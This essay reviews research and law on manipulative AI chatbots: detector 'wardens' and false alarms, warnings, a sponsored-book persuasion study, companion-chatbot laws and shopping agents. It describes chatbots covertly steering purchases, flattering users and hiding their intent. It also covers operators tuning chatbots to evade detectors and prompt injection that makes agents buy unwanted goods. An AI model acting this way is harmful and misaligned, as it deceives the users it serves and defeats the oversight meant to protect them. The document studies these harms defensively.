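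Whether that is good enough depends on how often the AI is manipulative. If *q* is the share of conversations with a manipulative AI, and following bad advice does as much harm as rejecting good advice, then the warden breaks even when

35.0*q* = 8.6(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* ≈ 0.20. The warden would do more harm than good if fewer than one conversation in five were manipulative.

In ordinary use, the share of manipulative conversations could be far lower. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) reports an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand involved severe "disempowerment", such as the AI confirming a user's false beliefs or taking over a personal decision. Disempowerment is not the same as having a hidden goal, so this figure is only a rough guide. But if one conversation in a thousand were manipulative, the warden would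 prevent as much harm as it caused only if following bad advice did about 245 times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

A warden makes much more sense for a chatbot built to sell water filters, because it might steer most of its customers, than for every conversation Ruth has with an AI.

Training may be more selective than warning. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 experiments on games and videos that teach people to recognise manipulative techniques, and found that this training helped people tell credible content from manipulative content. Other analyses, however, suggest that such training mostly makes people more inclined to call anything false. The 33 experiments also involved misinformation in general, not conversations with a persuasive chatbot.

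The true-and-false design suggested earlier for testing reflection would also work for testing warnings, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) already used most of it. In its four experiments, 3,996 US adults each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Researchers could repeat this and show a warning to a random half of each group. A selective warning would make the chatbot's arguments for conspiracy theories less persuasive, and would weaken its arguments against them by a smaller amount, if at all.

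### False alarms

A detector that is often right in an experiment can be mostly wrong in ordinary use. In *AI Watchdog*, the software's labels matched the researchers' script for 92 percent of replies in a preliminary test, but for only about 80 percent in the experiment. People who saw the dismissible alerts received about nine in response to scripted dark patterns and four at other times. Most of those four were probably false alarms. Some may have been correct, because the chatbot occasionally manipulated people without being instructed to, but when two of the researchers checked a sample of the ordinary replies, each found dark patterns in only 2 percent.

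At that rate, about two-thirds of the alerts were justified, but only because the researchers had made 10 of the 28 replies manipulative. If one reply in 100 were manipulative, the same software would raise about 9 correct alerts and 220 false ones over 1,000 replies, and Ruth would soon learn that nearly all of its alerts were false.

A general warning before the conversation avoids these errors because it doesn't depend on detecting manipulation. But it gives people the same reason for suspicion whether or not the chatbot is honest.

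### Getting used to warnings

People tend to notice a repeated warning less each time, which psychologists call habituation. Twitter's prompt to reconsider offensive replies lost some of its effect as users saw it more often. Research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite suggests that changing a warning's appearance slows this decline, and that people are less likely to disregard a warning that arrives when they aren't busy. Alerts during a conversation arrive while people are reading and deciding. That may be a bad time to get their attention, but it is the only time an alert can influence the choice they are making.

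Standard disclaimers on AI tools may already have this problem. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers saying AI output could be wrong did not substantially reduce trust, and that people rated disclaimers in a banner at the top of the page as the least influential. The paper suggests that people had come to see such banners as a routine part of the screen, but a banner may also be easy to overlook even the first time.

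None of the three main experiments measured habituation over repeated use. Orchinik and Rand showed each person the warning once. If every chatbot opened with the same four-sentence warning, people might click past it as they do with cookie notices. *AI Watchdog* showed many alerts, but only in a single session of 30 to 40 minutes. DISARM limits the problem by interrupting once, although a daily user would see its tags hundreds of times. To measure habituation, researchers could show warnings at random over several weeks and check whether the later ones still reduce belief shift.

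Komissarov argues that people learn more from being fooled by an AI in a safe setting than from reading that it can fool them. He teaches a course based on this idea but acknowledges that nobody has properly tested it for AI. The closest evidence comes from *AI Watchdog*, where people who wrote a manipulative message complied about as often as those who only read the briefing. But writing one message is a much weaker experience than being misled, and the groups were small.

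### Who would run the detector

DISARM had access to the chatbot's plans, which in practice only the company running the chatbot would have. A company that hides its aims from customers has no reason to reveal them through a warning label. An outside detector would have to work from the conversation alone. Smith and colleagues tried this without success. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model agreed with them barely more than chance would predict.

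The detectors in *AI Watchdog* and *LLM Wardens* also read only the conversation, and they did better, perhaps because their tasks were easier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues told the chatbot to give the less favoured option exactly one plain sentence, and told the detector to look for that kind of imbalance. The warden only had to notice that something was wrong and offer advice, not name the exact tactic. A company that knew how a detector worked could instruct its chatbot to steer people in ways the detector would miss.

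A detector also has to read every message. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82 percent of respondents considered their conversations with chatbots sensitive or highly sensitive. These messages could also reveal who is easiest to steer, because participants in *AI Watchdog* who trusted AI more also tended to comply more. The researchers therefore want detectors to run on people's own devices, although theirs ran on a server.

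A small model that fits on a phone might be good enough to act as the warden. When Wachowiak and colleagues had language models play the users, manipulative AIs succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with a strong one. But language models are a poor substitute for people, and in these simulations they often made different decisions from the human participants.

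Whoever runs the detector also gains influence over its users. People who used the warden rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5. A rival filter company could exploit such trust by offering Ruth a free detector that reported bias whenever a chatbot recommended a competitor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want independent auditors to check the detector as well as the chatbot.

Even an honest detector could do harm if it made people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. Smith and colleagues call this a "protective honeypot" and suggest that some warnings should help people leave the conversation or find another source of advice. They couldn't test how many people would leave, because their experiment required participants to send at least seven messages.

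## A second chance to refuse after a chatbot steers a purchase

A right to cancel would apply after people choose, whereas alerts and warnings reach them beforehand. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the closest experimental counterpart to such a right for AI. In this shopping study, 2,012 Americans chose an e-book, some of them with a chatbot that secretly promoted certain titles. They could then keep the book or take a dollar instead, and they decided again after learning which titles the researchers had promoted. Among people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot, the number keeping their book fell by about one in seven after the disclosure.

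### Choosing the book

The participants all read e-books regularly and expected to receive the book they chose from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. The books cost $7.40 on average. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the titles shown to each person and marked them as sponsored.

One group used an ordinary search page. The others used a chatbot that offered five books at a time and ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

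| Group | How the sponsored books stood out | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Top of each page of results | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | First in the list, but with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | The chatbot pushed them strongly | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels | The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
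| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | The chatbot pushed them subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference, so the large effect came from the instruction to persuade.

The chatbot praised sponsored books and matched them to the reader's tastes. It also added caveats to the other books or gave them only a single flat sentence. These last two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. The chatbot's use of each tactic wasn't randomized, however, so this doesn't prove that they caused the choice.

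The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and these people accounted for most of the low scores. Those who did notice bias in the persuasive chatbot were usually right about which books it favoured (80 percent). When the chatbot hid its intent, people reported bias about as often as they did with the search page, but twice as many chose a sponsored book with the chatbot.

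By contrast, the covert political chatbot tested by Velez and colleagues had almost no effect, partly because few conversations gave it a chance to persuade. A shopper who asks for a recommendation gives a chatbot that chance, and she may have no firm preference to defend.

### The book or a dollar

The researchers set the cash offer at a dollar because almost everyone in a pilot had taken $2 over the book. Most people still gave up the book for a dollar. They then learned the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and chose again.

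| Group | Kept the book at first | Then switched to the dollar | Switched from the dollar to the book | Net fall in keepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 133 of 402 (33.1%) | 10 | 5 | 4% |
| Neutral chatbot | 122 of 403 (30.3%) | 14 | 1 | 11% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 152 of 404 (37.6%) | 26 | 5 | 14% |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels | 155 of 400 (38.8%) | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 154 of 403 (38.2%) | 24 | 3 | 14% |

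Salvi and colleagues report the change as a fall of about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. That is a share of all participants, including the majority who had already taken the dollar and had no book left to refuse. As a share of those who had kept a book, the net fall in the three groups together is

(73 − 11) / 461 = 0.134

or a little under one in seven. Counting only the people who gave up a book, it is 73 of 461, or nearly one in six.

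These figures are much higher than the cancellation rates for doorstep sales, which rarely exceed a few percent. But a doorstep buyer who does nothing keeps the contract, whereas everyone here had to choose again, and taking the dollar was as easy as keeping the book.

### What the second choice tested

The second choice came immediately after the disclosure, so the experiment tested the combined effect of new information and a chance to revise. It can't show how waiting a few days would have affected that choice.

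The first choice partly tests whether a chance to revise helps people who don't know about the sponsorship. People in the two persuasion groups without labels could back out for a dollar before anyone told them about it, and they did so no more often than people who had used the search page. A second chance alone therefore didn't undo the steering. After the researchers disclosed the sponsorship, people who had used a chatbot became more likely to back out.

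However, some of those people may have been reacting to the disclosure itself rather than to having been steered. The neutral chatbot had only listed the sponsored book first, yet 14 of the 122 people who had kept a book from it gave the book up. As a share of all participants, the net fall in the persuasion groups was only about 2 points larger than in the neutral group, a difference that could be chance. People who have just learned that an experiment was about manipulation may give up a book they like because they no longer trust anything the chatbot told them, or in protest, which cost only a dollar here.

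The published results also combine people who had picked sponsored books with people who had not. In the persuasion groups, 461 people initially kept a book, and 73 of them later gave it up. If those 461 had chosen sponsored titles as often as everyone else in their group, about 242 of them had a sponsored book. If all 73 who switched were among those 242, 30 percent of the people with a sponsored book reversed their choice. If sponsorship made no difference to who switched, 16 percent did. Most sponsored choices would remain in place in either case.

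Under a right to cancel, Ruth would get her money back, but these participants had paid nothing and were offered only a dollar for a book that typically cost seven. Many who kept their book would probably have taken a full refund, with or without the disclosure.

Participants also could not exchange their book for one of the others, so someone who still wanted a novel but would have preferred a different one had no way to say so. If the chatbot steered people mainly by making the alternatives sound dull, the obvious remedy would be to show them the alternatives again with fair descriptions.

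### Conviction or consistency

Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot truly convinced people that they wanted the book. If people had merely gone along with the chatbot, they should have given up the book when offered cash. Instead, they kept it at least as often as people whom no one had tried to persuade, were about as confident that it suited them, and said they were about as likely to read it. Most of those who kept it chose to keep it again after learning about the promotion.

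Another possibility is that people stick with their choices regardless of how they made them, as doorstep buyers may do. Attachment to the book seems a weak explanation, since about six in ten had given theirs up for a dollar at the first opportunity. A wish to be consistent is more plausible, because people had decided to keep the book only minutes earlier. That wish would lead them to keep their choice whether or not the chatbot had steered it.

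The experiment gives little reason to prefer either interpretation, partly because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. The researchers picked them at random from titles that matched the reader's request, and the whole catalogue came from readers' lists of the decade's best books. If the chatbot steered someone from one good thriller to another, they could keep the second without any special conviction, just because it was also good. They also could not judge a book's quality from the fact that it was sponsored.

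A better test would give some people a random book from the same five, then let everyone swap their book for one of the other four, described neutrally. People steered by the chatbot should keep their book more often than people given one at random if persuasion creates conviction, and about equally often if people simply stick with what they have. Repeating the offer a week later to a random half of each group would show whether the extra time leads more people to swap.

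The stakes are different for Ruth, whom the chatbot steered to a £960 contract she may not need. Learning about a sales commission might prompt her to check whether her water is unsafe. The book experiment could therefore understate how many people would reverse a choice that was bad for them. It could also overstate the number, because Ruth would have to act to cancel after signing, and she might never learn about the commission.

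### Why labels did little

Participants in the labelled group were warned at the start that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. More than half still chose a promoted book. By contrast, the general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved political persuasion.

The difference may be smaller than it looks. The persuasive chatbot raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points compared with the neutral one, and labels cut that increase by 5.7 points, or about a sixth. But the margin of error for the labels' effect runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so labels could have removed more than two-fifths of the increase. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so participants were not randomly assigned to see the labels.

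The two outcomes aren't directly comparable either, because a political attitude can move by any number of points, while a shopper chooses one book. Suppose that after a chatbot's sales talk, Ruth rates one filter 20 points above the next. A warning that halved this effect would leave the filter 10 points ahead, and she would still buy it. Labels might likewise have weakened people's enthusiasm for the sponsored books without changing which book came first.

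If labels are weaker than warnings, one reason may be that they describe a product's status rather than the chatbot's methods. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the two kinds of information directly. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (out of 100) |
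|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| An "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Almost everyone remembered the label, but nearly everyone without it also knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. The fuller disclosure stated which side the chatbot would take, how it would persuade people and that it had been instructed to conceal its goal. People who saw this disclosure argued back more and were more aware of the attempt to persuade them. A similar label, a banner that read only "This chatbot is AI, not human", made no detectable difference in the experiment on flattery by Ibrahim and colleagues.

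The book shoppers knew more than that, since the warning had told them that the chatbot would promote some products. But the label marked only the promoted books, and the tactics most closely linked to a sponsored choice were the caveats and flat descriptions that the chatbot gave to the unlabelled ones. These looked like ordinary, honest reviews. Orchinik and Rand's warning that an AI might present information selectively would have been more useful here. A shop could test this by replacing the label with a sentence such as "This assistant may describe other books less favourably."

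People may also overlook labels or not count them as evidence of bias. Only 39.9 percent of the labelled group said they had noticed any bias, although someone who had seen a labelled advertisement might reasonably answer no. In an earlier experiment with 179 people, reported in *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) put product placements in a chatbot's answers. About half of participants noticed no advertising, even with a disclosure on the screen. The persuasive chatbot in the book study sometimes used the label in its pitch, presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

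A warned voter can return to the opinion she already had, but many book shoppers had no earlier favourite, and everything they knew about the alternatives came from the same chatbot. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently outside politics.

### Keeping promotion out of the answer

The neutral chatbot had the same sponsored books in the same prominent position but no instructions to sell them, and only 26.8 percent of people chose one. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest safeguards that don't depend on shoppers noticing anything: separating recommendations from commercial aims, having independent auditors check a chatbot's instructions, or limiting the persuasive techniques it may use.

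Advertising in chatbots is already common. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that ChatGPT had ads in 89 countries and had attracted more than 100,000 advertisers. OpenAI says that it labels these ads clearly and that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If so, the ads are closer to the neutral chatbot than to the persuasive one, and the 61.2 percent figure is a poor guide to their effect. That figure shows what could happen if a company let advertisers influence the chatbot's answers.

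Researchers have begun to compare the two arrangements. *LLMAdBench* (2026) keeps the question, answer and advertisement the same but varies where the ad appears and whether it carries a disclosure. It records which version people prefer, but preferences alone may not be a reliable guide, because people in the book experiment rated their experience with the persuasive chatbot as highly as with the neutral one.

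Separating the advertisement from the answer would do little for Ruth if she were using the filter company's own chatbot. A general assistant can give an independent answer and place an advertisement beside it, but a seller's chatbot is there to sell and may not give an independent answer at all.

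## Laws that interrupt AI use and automated buying

Several American states require chatbot companies to interrupt long conversations, mostly with a reminder every few hours. These reminders demand little of users and would come too late to affect a conversation as short as Ruth's. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe are also considering new rules for AI agents that buy things on a person's behalf.

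### Reminders every three hours

New York's rule came first, taking effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies that operate an "AI companion" to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues, though operators need not show the opening notice more than once a day.

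The rule protects users of any age but applies to few chatbots. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. To qualify, a system must remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service or to inform people about its own products. If Ruth lived in New York, the law probably wouldn't require the filter company's chatbot to give her a reminder.

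California's first law covers more chatbots but requires reminders for fewer people. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as those sold as companions. The law requires periodic reminders only for users the operator knows to be minors, who must be told at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier draft would have required reminders for all users, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*.

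Users can ignore either reminder, since neither law makes them reply, wait or stop. Penalties apply to operators that fail to show the notice, and in New York they can reach $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Governor Hochul's announcement, published in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the notices under "Interrupt extended use", but the statute requires no interruption beyond the notice itself. California's reminder is closer to a reconsideration prompt than New York's because it suggests doing something else.

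Ten other states had passed similar laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Hawaii's is already in force, and the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All ten require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, but they differ on whether one notice at the start is enough or operators must repeat it.

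Washington's law has one of the stricter reminder schedules. From 1 January 2027, operators must remind adults every three hours, and minors every hour, that the chatbot is not human, as Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reports. The hourly rule also covers chatbots directed at minors, and operators must take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows that Oregon's law takes effect on the same day but defines companion chatbots more narrowly.

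Some companies introduced reminders before any of these laws took effect. Character.AI, which runs a companion app, announced in December 2024 that it would notify users after an hour-long session. New York and California later required a reminder only every three hours. In August 2025 OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, and users can dismiss them with a tap. In December 2025 draft rules from China's internet regulator for human-like AI services called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

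### From reminders to limits

California has since gone beyond reminders and set time limits for children. On 10 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that admit children to limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits.

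This is much stronger friction than a reminder, because a child who does nothing is cut off. But the law does not define how long a child must stay away before a new session begins, so an operator might allow another hour after a very short break. The daily limit covers all of one operator's companion chatbots, but a child who reaches it can switch to another company's.

The limits may also affect adults. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections, and it must not relax the default settings until it actually knows that a user is an adult.

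| Law | Who gets reminders | How often | What else limits use | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law | All users | At the start, then every three hours | Nothing | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Every three hours | Nothing | 1 January 2026 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | All users | At the start, then every three hours; hourly for minors | No time limit | 1 January 2027 |
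| California, Adam's Law | Children | "Periodically", with no fixed interval | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | 1 July 2027 |

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes the three-hour reminder in SB 243, but the new limits and reminders do not begin until 1 July. California would therefore have no periodic reminder for minors in the first half of 2027.

In October 2026, New York regulated what chatbots do instead of how long children use them. Governor Hochul signed a law on 28 October that prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot interacts with anyone under 18, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) contains the same list, sets no timer and leaves the older three-hour reminder in place. The ban starts on 1 January 2027.

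Several of the features the bill prohibits are ways of influencing people. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, present outputs as its own opinions or make emotional appeals. It also may not use personal information that the minor gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, which would make it harder to build up influence over weeks by returning to a child's worries.

The bill also covers more chatbots than the older law. It includes generative AI systems that hold a continuing conversation, and it exempts a customer service bot only if the bot can't discuss anything else. But the list doesn't prohibit ordinary persuasion through factual claims. A chatbot could give 20 plausible claims about tap water, some of them false, to a 16-year-old without flattering her or claiming to have an opinion. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, supplying facts was the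 most persuasive strategy.

Content rules are also harder to apply than a timer, because a regulator and a company could easily disagree about whether a phrase like "good question" is flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that some of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

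### A nine-minute conversation and a three-hour timer

The persuasive conversations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted nine minutes on average. A user could have 20 of them in a row before a three-hour reminder appeared:

180 minutes ÷ 9 minutes = 20

Six nine-minute conversations would fit within even California's one-hour limit. Someone who talks to a chatbot for nine minutes every evening would never reach either threshold, however much the conversations changed her beliefs.

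New York's notice at the start of an interaction avoids the timing problem, but it gives people little useful information. It tells them they are talking to a machine, much like the "AI-generated" label that failed to reduce persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions did reduce persuasion, but neither New York's reminder nor the one in SB 243 has to mention them.

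Legislators wrote the reminders mainly for other problems, so it would be unfair to judge them only by this standard. New York's companion law and SB 243 also require operators to respond when users express suicidal thoughts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of Adam's Law, *SB 1119*, cites research on the "addictive nature" of companion chatbots. A person who has confided in a companion for months may forget that it is a program, or stay up with it until three in the morning. For her, a reminder after three hours at least comes at a relevant time. The people in the label experiment had no such relationship, so their results can't show that a reminder would be useless to her.

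The laws will produce little evidence on whether reminders help even with dependence. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year on crisis referrals and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The reports may include only the information on the statute's list, which does not cover reminders, whether users take breaks, session length or attachment.

Adam's Law may reveal more, because independent auditors must describe the protections an operator has adopted and include documentation of any tests of whether they work. But the first audits are due in 2029 at the earliest, smaller companies are exempt until 2032, and the public will see only a high-level summary. The law also requires operators to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, but a parent might easily find the time limit without it changing how attached the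 child is.

Washington could provide a better test, because 17-year-olds there will get hourly reminders and 18-year-olds will get them every three hours. Researchers with access to usage data could compare the two groups. If hourly reminders shorten sessions, use should rise more at age 18 in Washington than in states without the rule. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Washington also protects minors from manipulative techniques that deepen emotional attachment. An operator could get a clearer answer by showing reminders at different intervals to randomly chosen adults, as long as none waited more than three hours. It should also measure beliefs and attachment, since someone might log off sooner and remain just as convinced.

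### Arguments over time limits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes legal time limits. In the ITIF report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) also advises lawmakers against relying on warning labels, checking every user's age or encouraging the idea that chatbots are addictive. Ambrose argues that such rules treat all families alike and could cut children off from useful tools. Nearly 100 state bills on chatbots might also leave companies with conflicting duties in different states.

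Ambrose does not object to time limits that parents choose. The report praises a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, for letting parents set them, although it calls the bill flawed in other ways. The dispute with California is therefore mainly about whether a child should have a limit unless a parent removes it, as under Adam's Law, or only if a parent sets one, as Ambrose prefers.

The default probably matters a lot, as it does with contracts that lapse unless the buyer confirms them. California's rule protects children whose parents never open the settings, and those children may need it most. But it also restricts a 17-year-old who studies with a chatbot for three hours and whose parents will not link an account. Neither side's argument establishes how many children are in each group.

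Supporters doubt that parents can protect children online alone. When Newsom announced Adam's Law and a dozen other measures on children's internet use, he said that "parents can't compete" with the engineering and algorithms behind the products, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. OpenAI also supported the chatbot law, saying that it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. OpenAI had some stake in the approach, since the bill built on a ballot measure that it had proposed with the advocacy group Common Sense Media and later dropped.

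Other companies were less supportive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) records that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found the bill too prescriptive. TechNet, an industry group, complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said its costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. The final law partly addresses the last two objections by removing SB 243's separate rules for minors and exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032.

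### When an AI agent makes the purchase

The laws described so far interrupt a person who is using a chatbot, but an AI agent can also act for someone who is not there. Suppose Ruth tells an agent to "sort out the chalky water" and goes to bed. By morning, the agent could have compared 40 water filters and signed a two-year contract.

Requiring the agent to wait three days would achieve nothing by itself, because the agent has no impulse that would fade and can resume exactly where it stopped. A delay could help only if Ruth learned of the purchase in the meantime and could stop it. The law professors Bartholomew and Becher write in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that consumer law assumes that somewhere in the transaction "a person is deliberating".

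The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires buyers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, usually by pressing a clearly labelled button. Busch (2026) writes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that it is unclear whether an AI agent can do this for a person or whether the person must confirm separately. Some agents click through websites as a human would, but others exchange data directly with the seller's system and never encounter a button.

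The same uncertainty affects the right to cancel. A buyer keeps this right when an agent places the order, but it now lets her consider the purchase for the first time rather than reconsider it, and only if she learns of the purchase before the right expires.

Under the EU's 14-day right of withdrawal, Ruth would probably find out about a filter in time, because it would arrive at her door. A service is easier to miss. If an agent switched her electricity supplier on the first of the month and told her in a summary on the thirtieth, the 14 days would be over. The period is extended when a trader fails to explain the right to the buyer, but this might not help Ruth, because the supplier may have explained it to the agent. Busch notes that it is not yet settled how duties to inform consumers should work when an agent receives the information.

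An agent could also make cancelling much easier. Busch suggests that sellers might have to offer a "withdrawal API", a channel through which software can cancel a purchase, alongside the withdrawal button for people. Ruth could then tell her agent to cancel anything she hadn't approved within ten days. This would in effect turn her right to cancel into opt-in confirmation, because doing nothing would cancel the purchase instead of keeping it. If many people did this, inertia would no longer limit the number of cancellations, and sellers might raise prices to cover the returns.

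Busch expects countdown timers, repeated nagging and messages that shame people for declining to affect agents less than they affect people, though he calls this benefit unproven. But a dishonest seller can hide instructions in a web page that make an agent buy something its user never wanted, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent run by a company that sells filters may also favour that company's filters without any outside interference.

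### What new rules would require

In the United States, the main proposal for shopping agents is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it would do the following:

- Let people appoint a registered agent to act for them on large online platforms, which would have to give the agent the same access as its user.
- Require agents to follow the user's instructions, avoid self-dealing and keep records that others can audit.
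- Ban agents from using people's data for advertising or profiling.
- Direct the government's standards institute, NIST, to find or develop ways for people to grant limited permission to an agent and withdraw it later.

The ban on self-dealing is the part of the bill most relevant to the e-book experiment, where the chatbot promoted titles for a hidden sponsor. It would apply to an agent acting for Ruth, but probably not to a filter company's own sales chatbot. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays if the agent misunderstands. For example, someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" could end up with a far more expensive room than she expected. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it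 again.

In Europe, such rules would probably come through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned update of EU consumer law. The European Commission was still preparing its proposal in July 2026, when Busch reported that it was due in the third quarter. He expected targeted amendments instead of a complete rewrite, and urged the Commission to settle how people consent to payments that an agent makes. He argued that waiting was now riskier than acting early because companies were already releasing shopping agents.

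Busch's most direct suggestion for adding friction is a "circuit-breaker", which would stop an agent and require renewed human confirmation above a certain price or for certain kinds of product. He also suggests that lighter rules might be enough when a person reviews each purchase, because she has a last chance to catch a mistake, but that the agent would need stricter design rules when nobody does. Bartholomew and Becher also want an "off button" that lets people turn off automation for buying decisions with personal or political meaning, such as gifts or boycotts.

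A circuit-breaker's effect would depend heavily on how lawmakers measured the price. A threshold of £200 per payment would not be triggered by Ruth's filter at £40 a month, even though the whole contract costs £960. A threshold based on the total commitment would catch it. But if the threshold were too low, it would interrupt her over every grocery order, and she would soon approve requests without reading them.

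A confirmation step protects people best from purchases they never wanted, and much less from purchases the AI has persuaded them to make. If Ruth has spent 20 minutes hearing from the same agent that her water is unsafe, she will gladly press "confirm", especially if the agent also wrote the summary on the screen. To give her a reason to reconsider, the screen would need information from elsewhere, such as the total cost, any commission the agent's provider earns and an independent test of the water.

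## Which preference to respect: deliberative polling as a standard

A confirmation screen can show whether someone wants a purchase now. But if an AI has already changed what they want, it isn't clear whether a safeguard should protect the preference they had before, the one they have now, or the one they would have if they knew more and thought it over. Philosophers have tried to define this last preference, but critics doubt that it always exists. A 2026 project instead compares a chatbot's influence with what happens when ordinary citizens debate an issue at length.

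Ruth's brother Colin, a hospital nurse, hoped in January to become a ward manager. By July, after six months of talking to a chatbot about his work, he wanted to retrain as a data analyst. The chatbot told him, correctly, that analysts rarely work nights. It also kept telling him that he had an exceptional mind for numbers, and it never mentioned how many people finish the £9,000 training course without finding a job. His hospital made him wait 30 days before he could resign. Colin thought it over and still wanted to leave, but it is hard to say whether the wait protected him from anything.

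### What a reflective preference is

The idea of a reflective preference, one that survives informed reflection, comes partly from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Many animals want things, but Frankfurt argues that only humans seem able to want "to be different, in their preferences and purposes, from what they are". Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want one is a second-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug, to understand them, without wanting to take it.

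Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to act on a different desire. In a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, such an addict can say that "a force other than his own" moves him.

Colin is glad that he wants the new job. If he suspected that he only envied a friend's salary, he might wish he didn't want it, and a pause could give him time to act on that wish. But the chatbot's praise may have changed both his ambition and his idea of the kind of person he should be, so the two now agree. Frankfurt thought that people exercise free will by bringing their will into line with their second-order desires, and that they may feel a lack of freedom if they know the match is not their own doing. Colin doesn't know how much the chatbot contributed, so nothing feels wrong to him.

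Richard Brandt put more weight on facts. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt considered a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, "cognitive psychotherapy", a process in which the person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moment. Brandt excluded evaluative language, rewards and punishments, artificially induced moods and the influence of anyone's prestige from this process. A conversation in which a chatbot praises Colin's mind would not qualify, but a desire that began there could still survive the process later.

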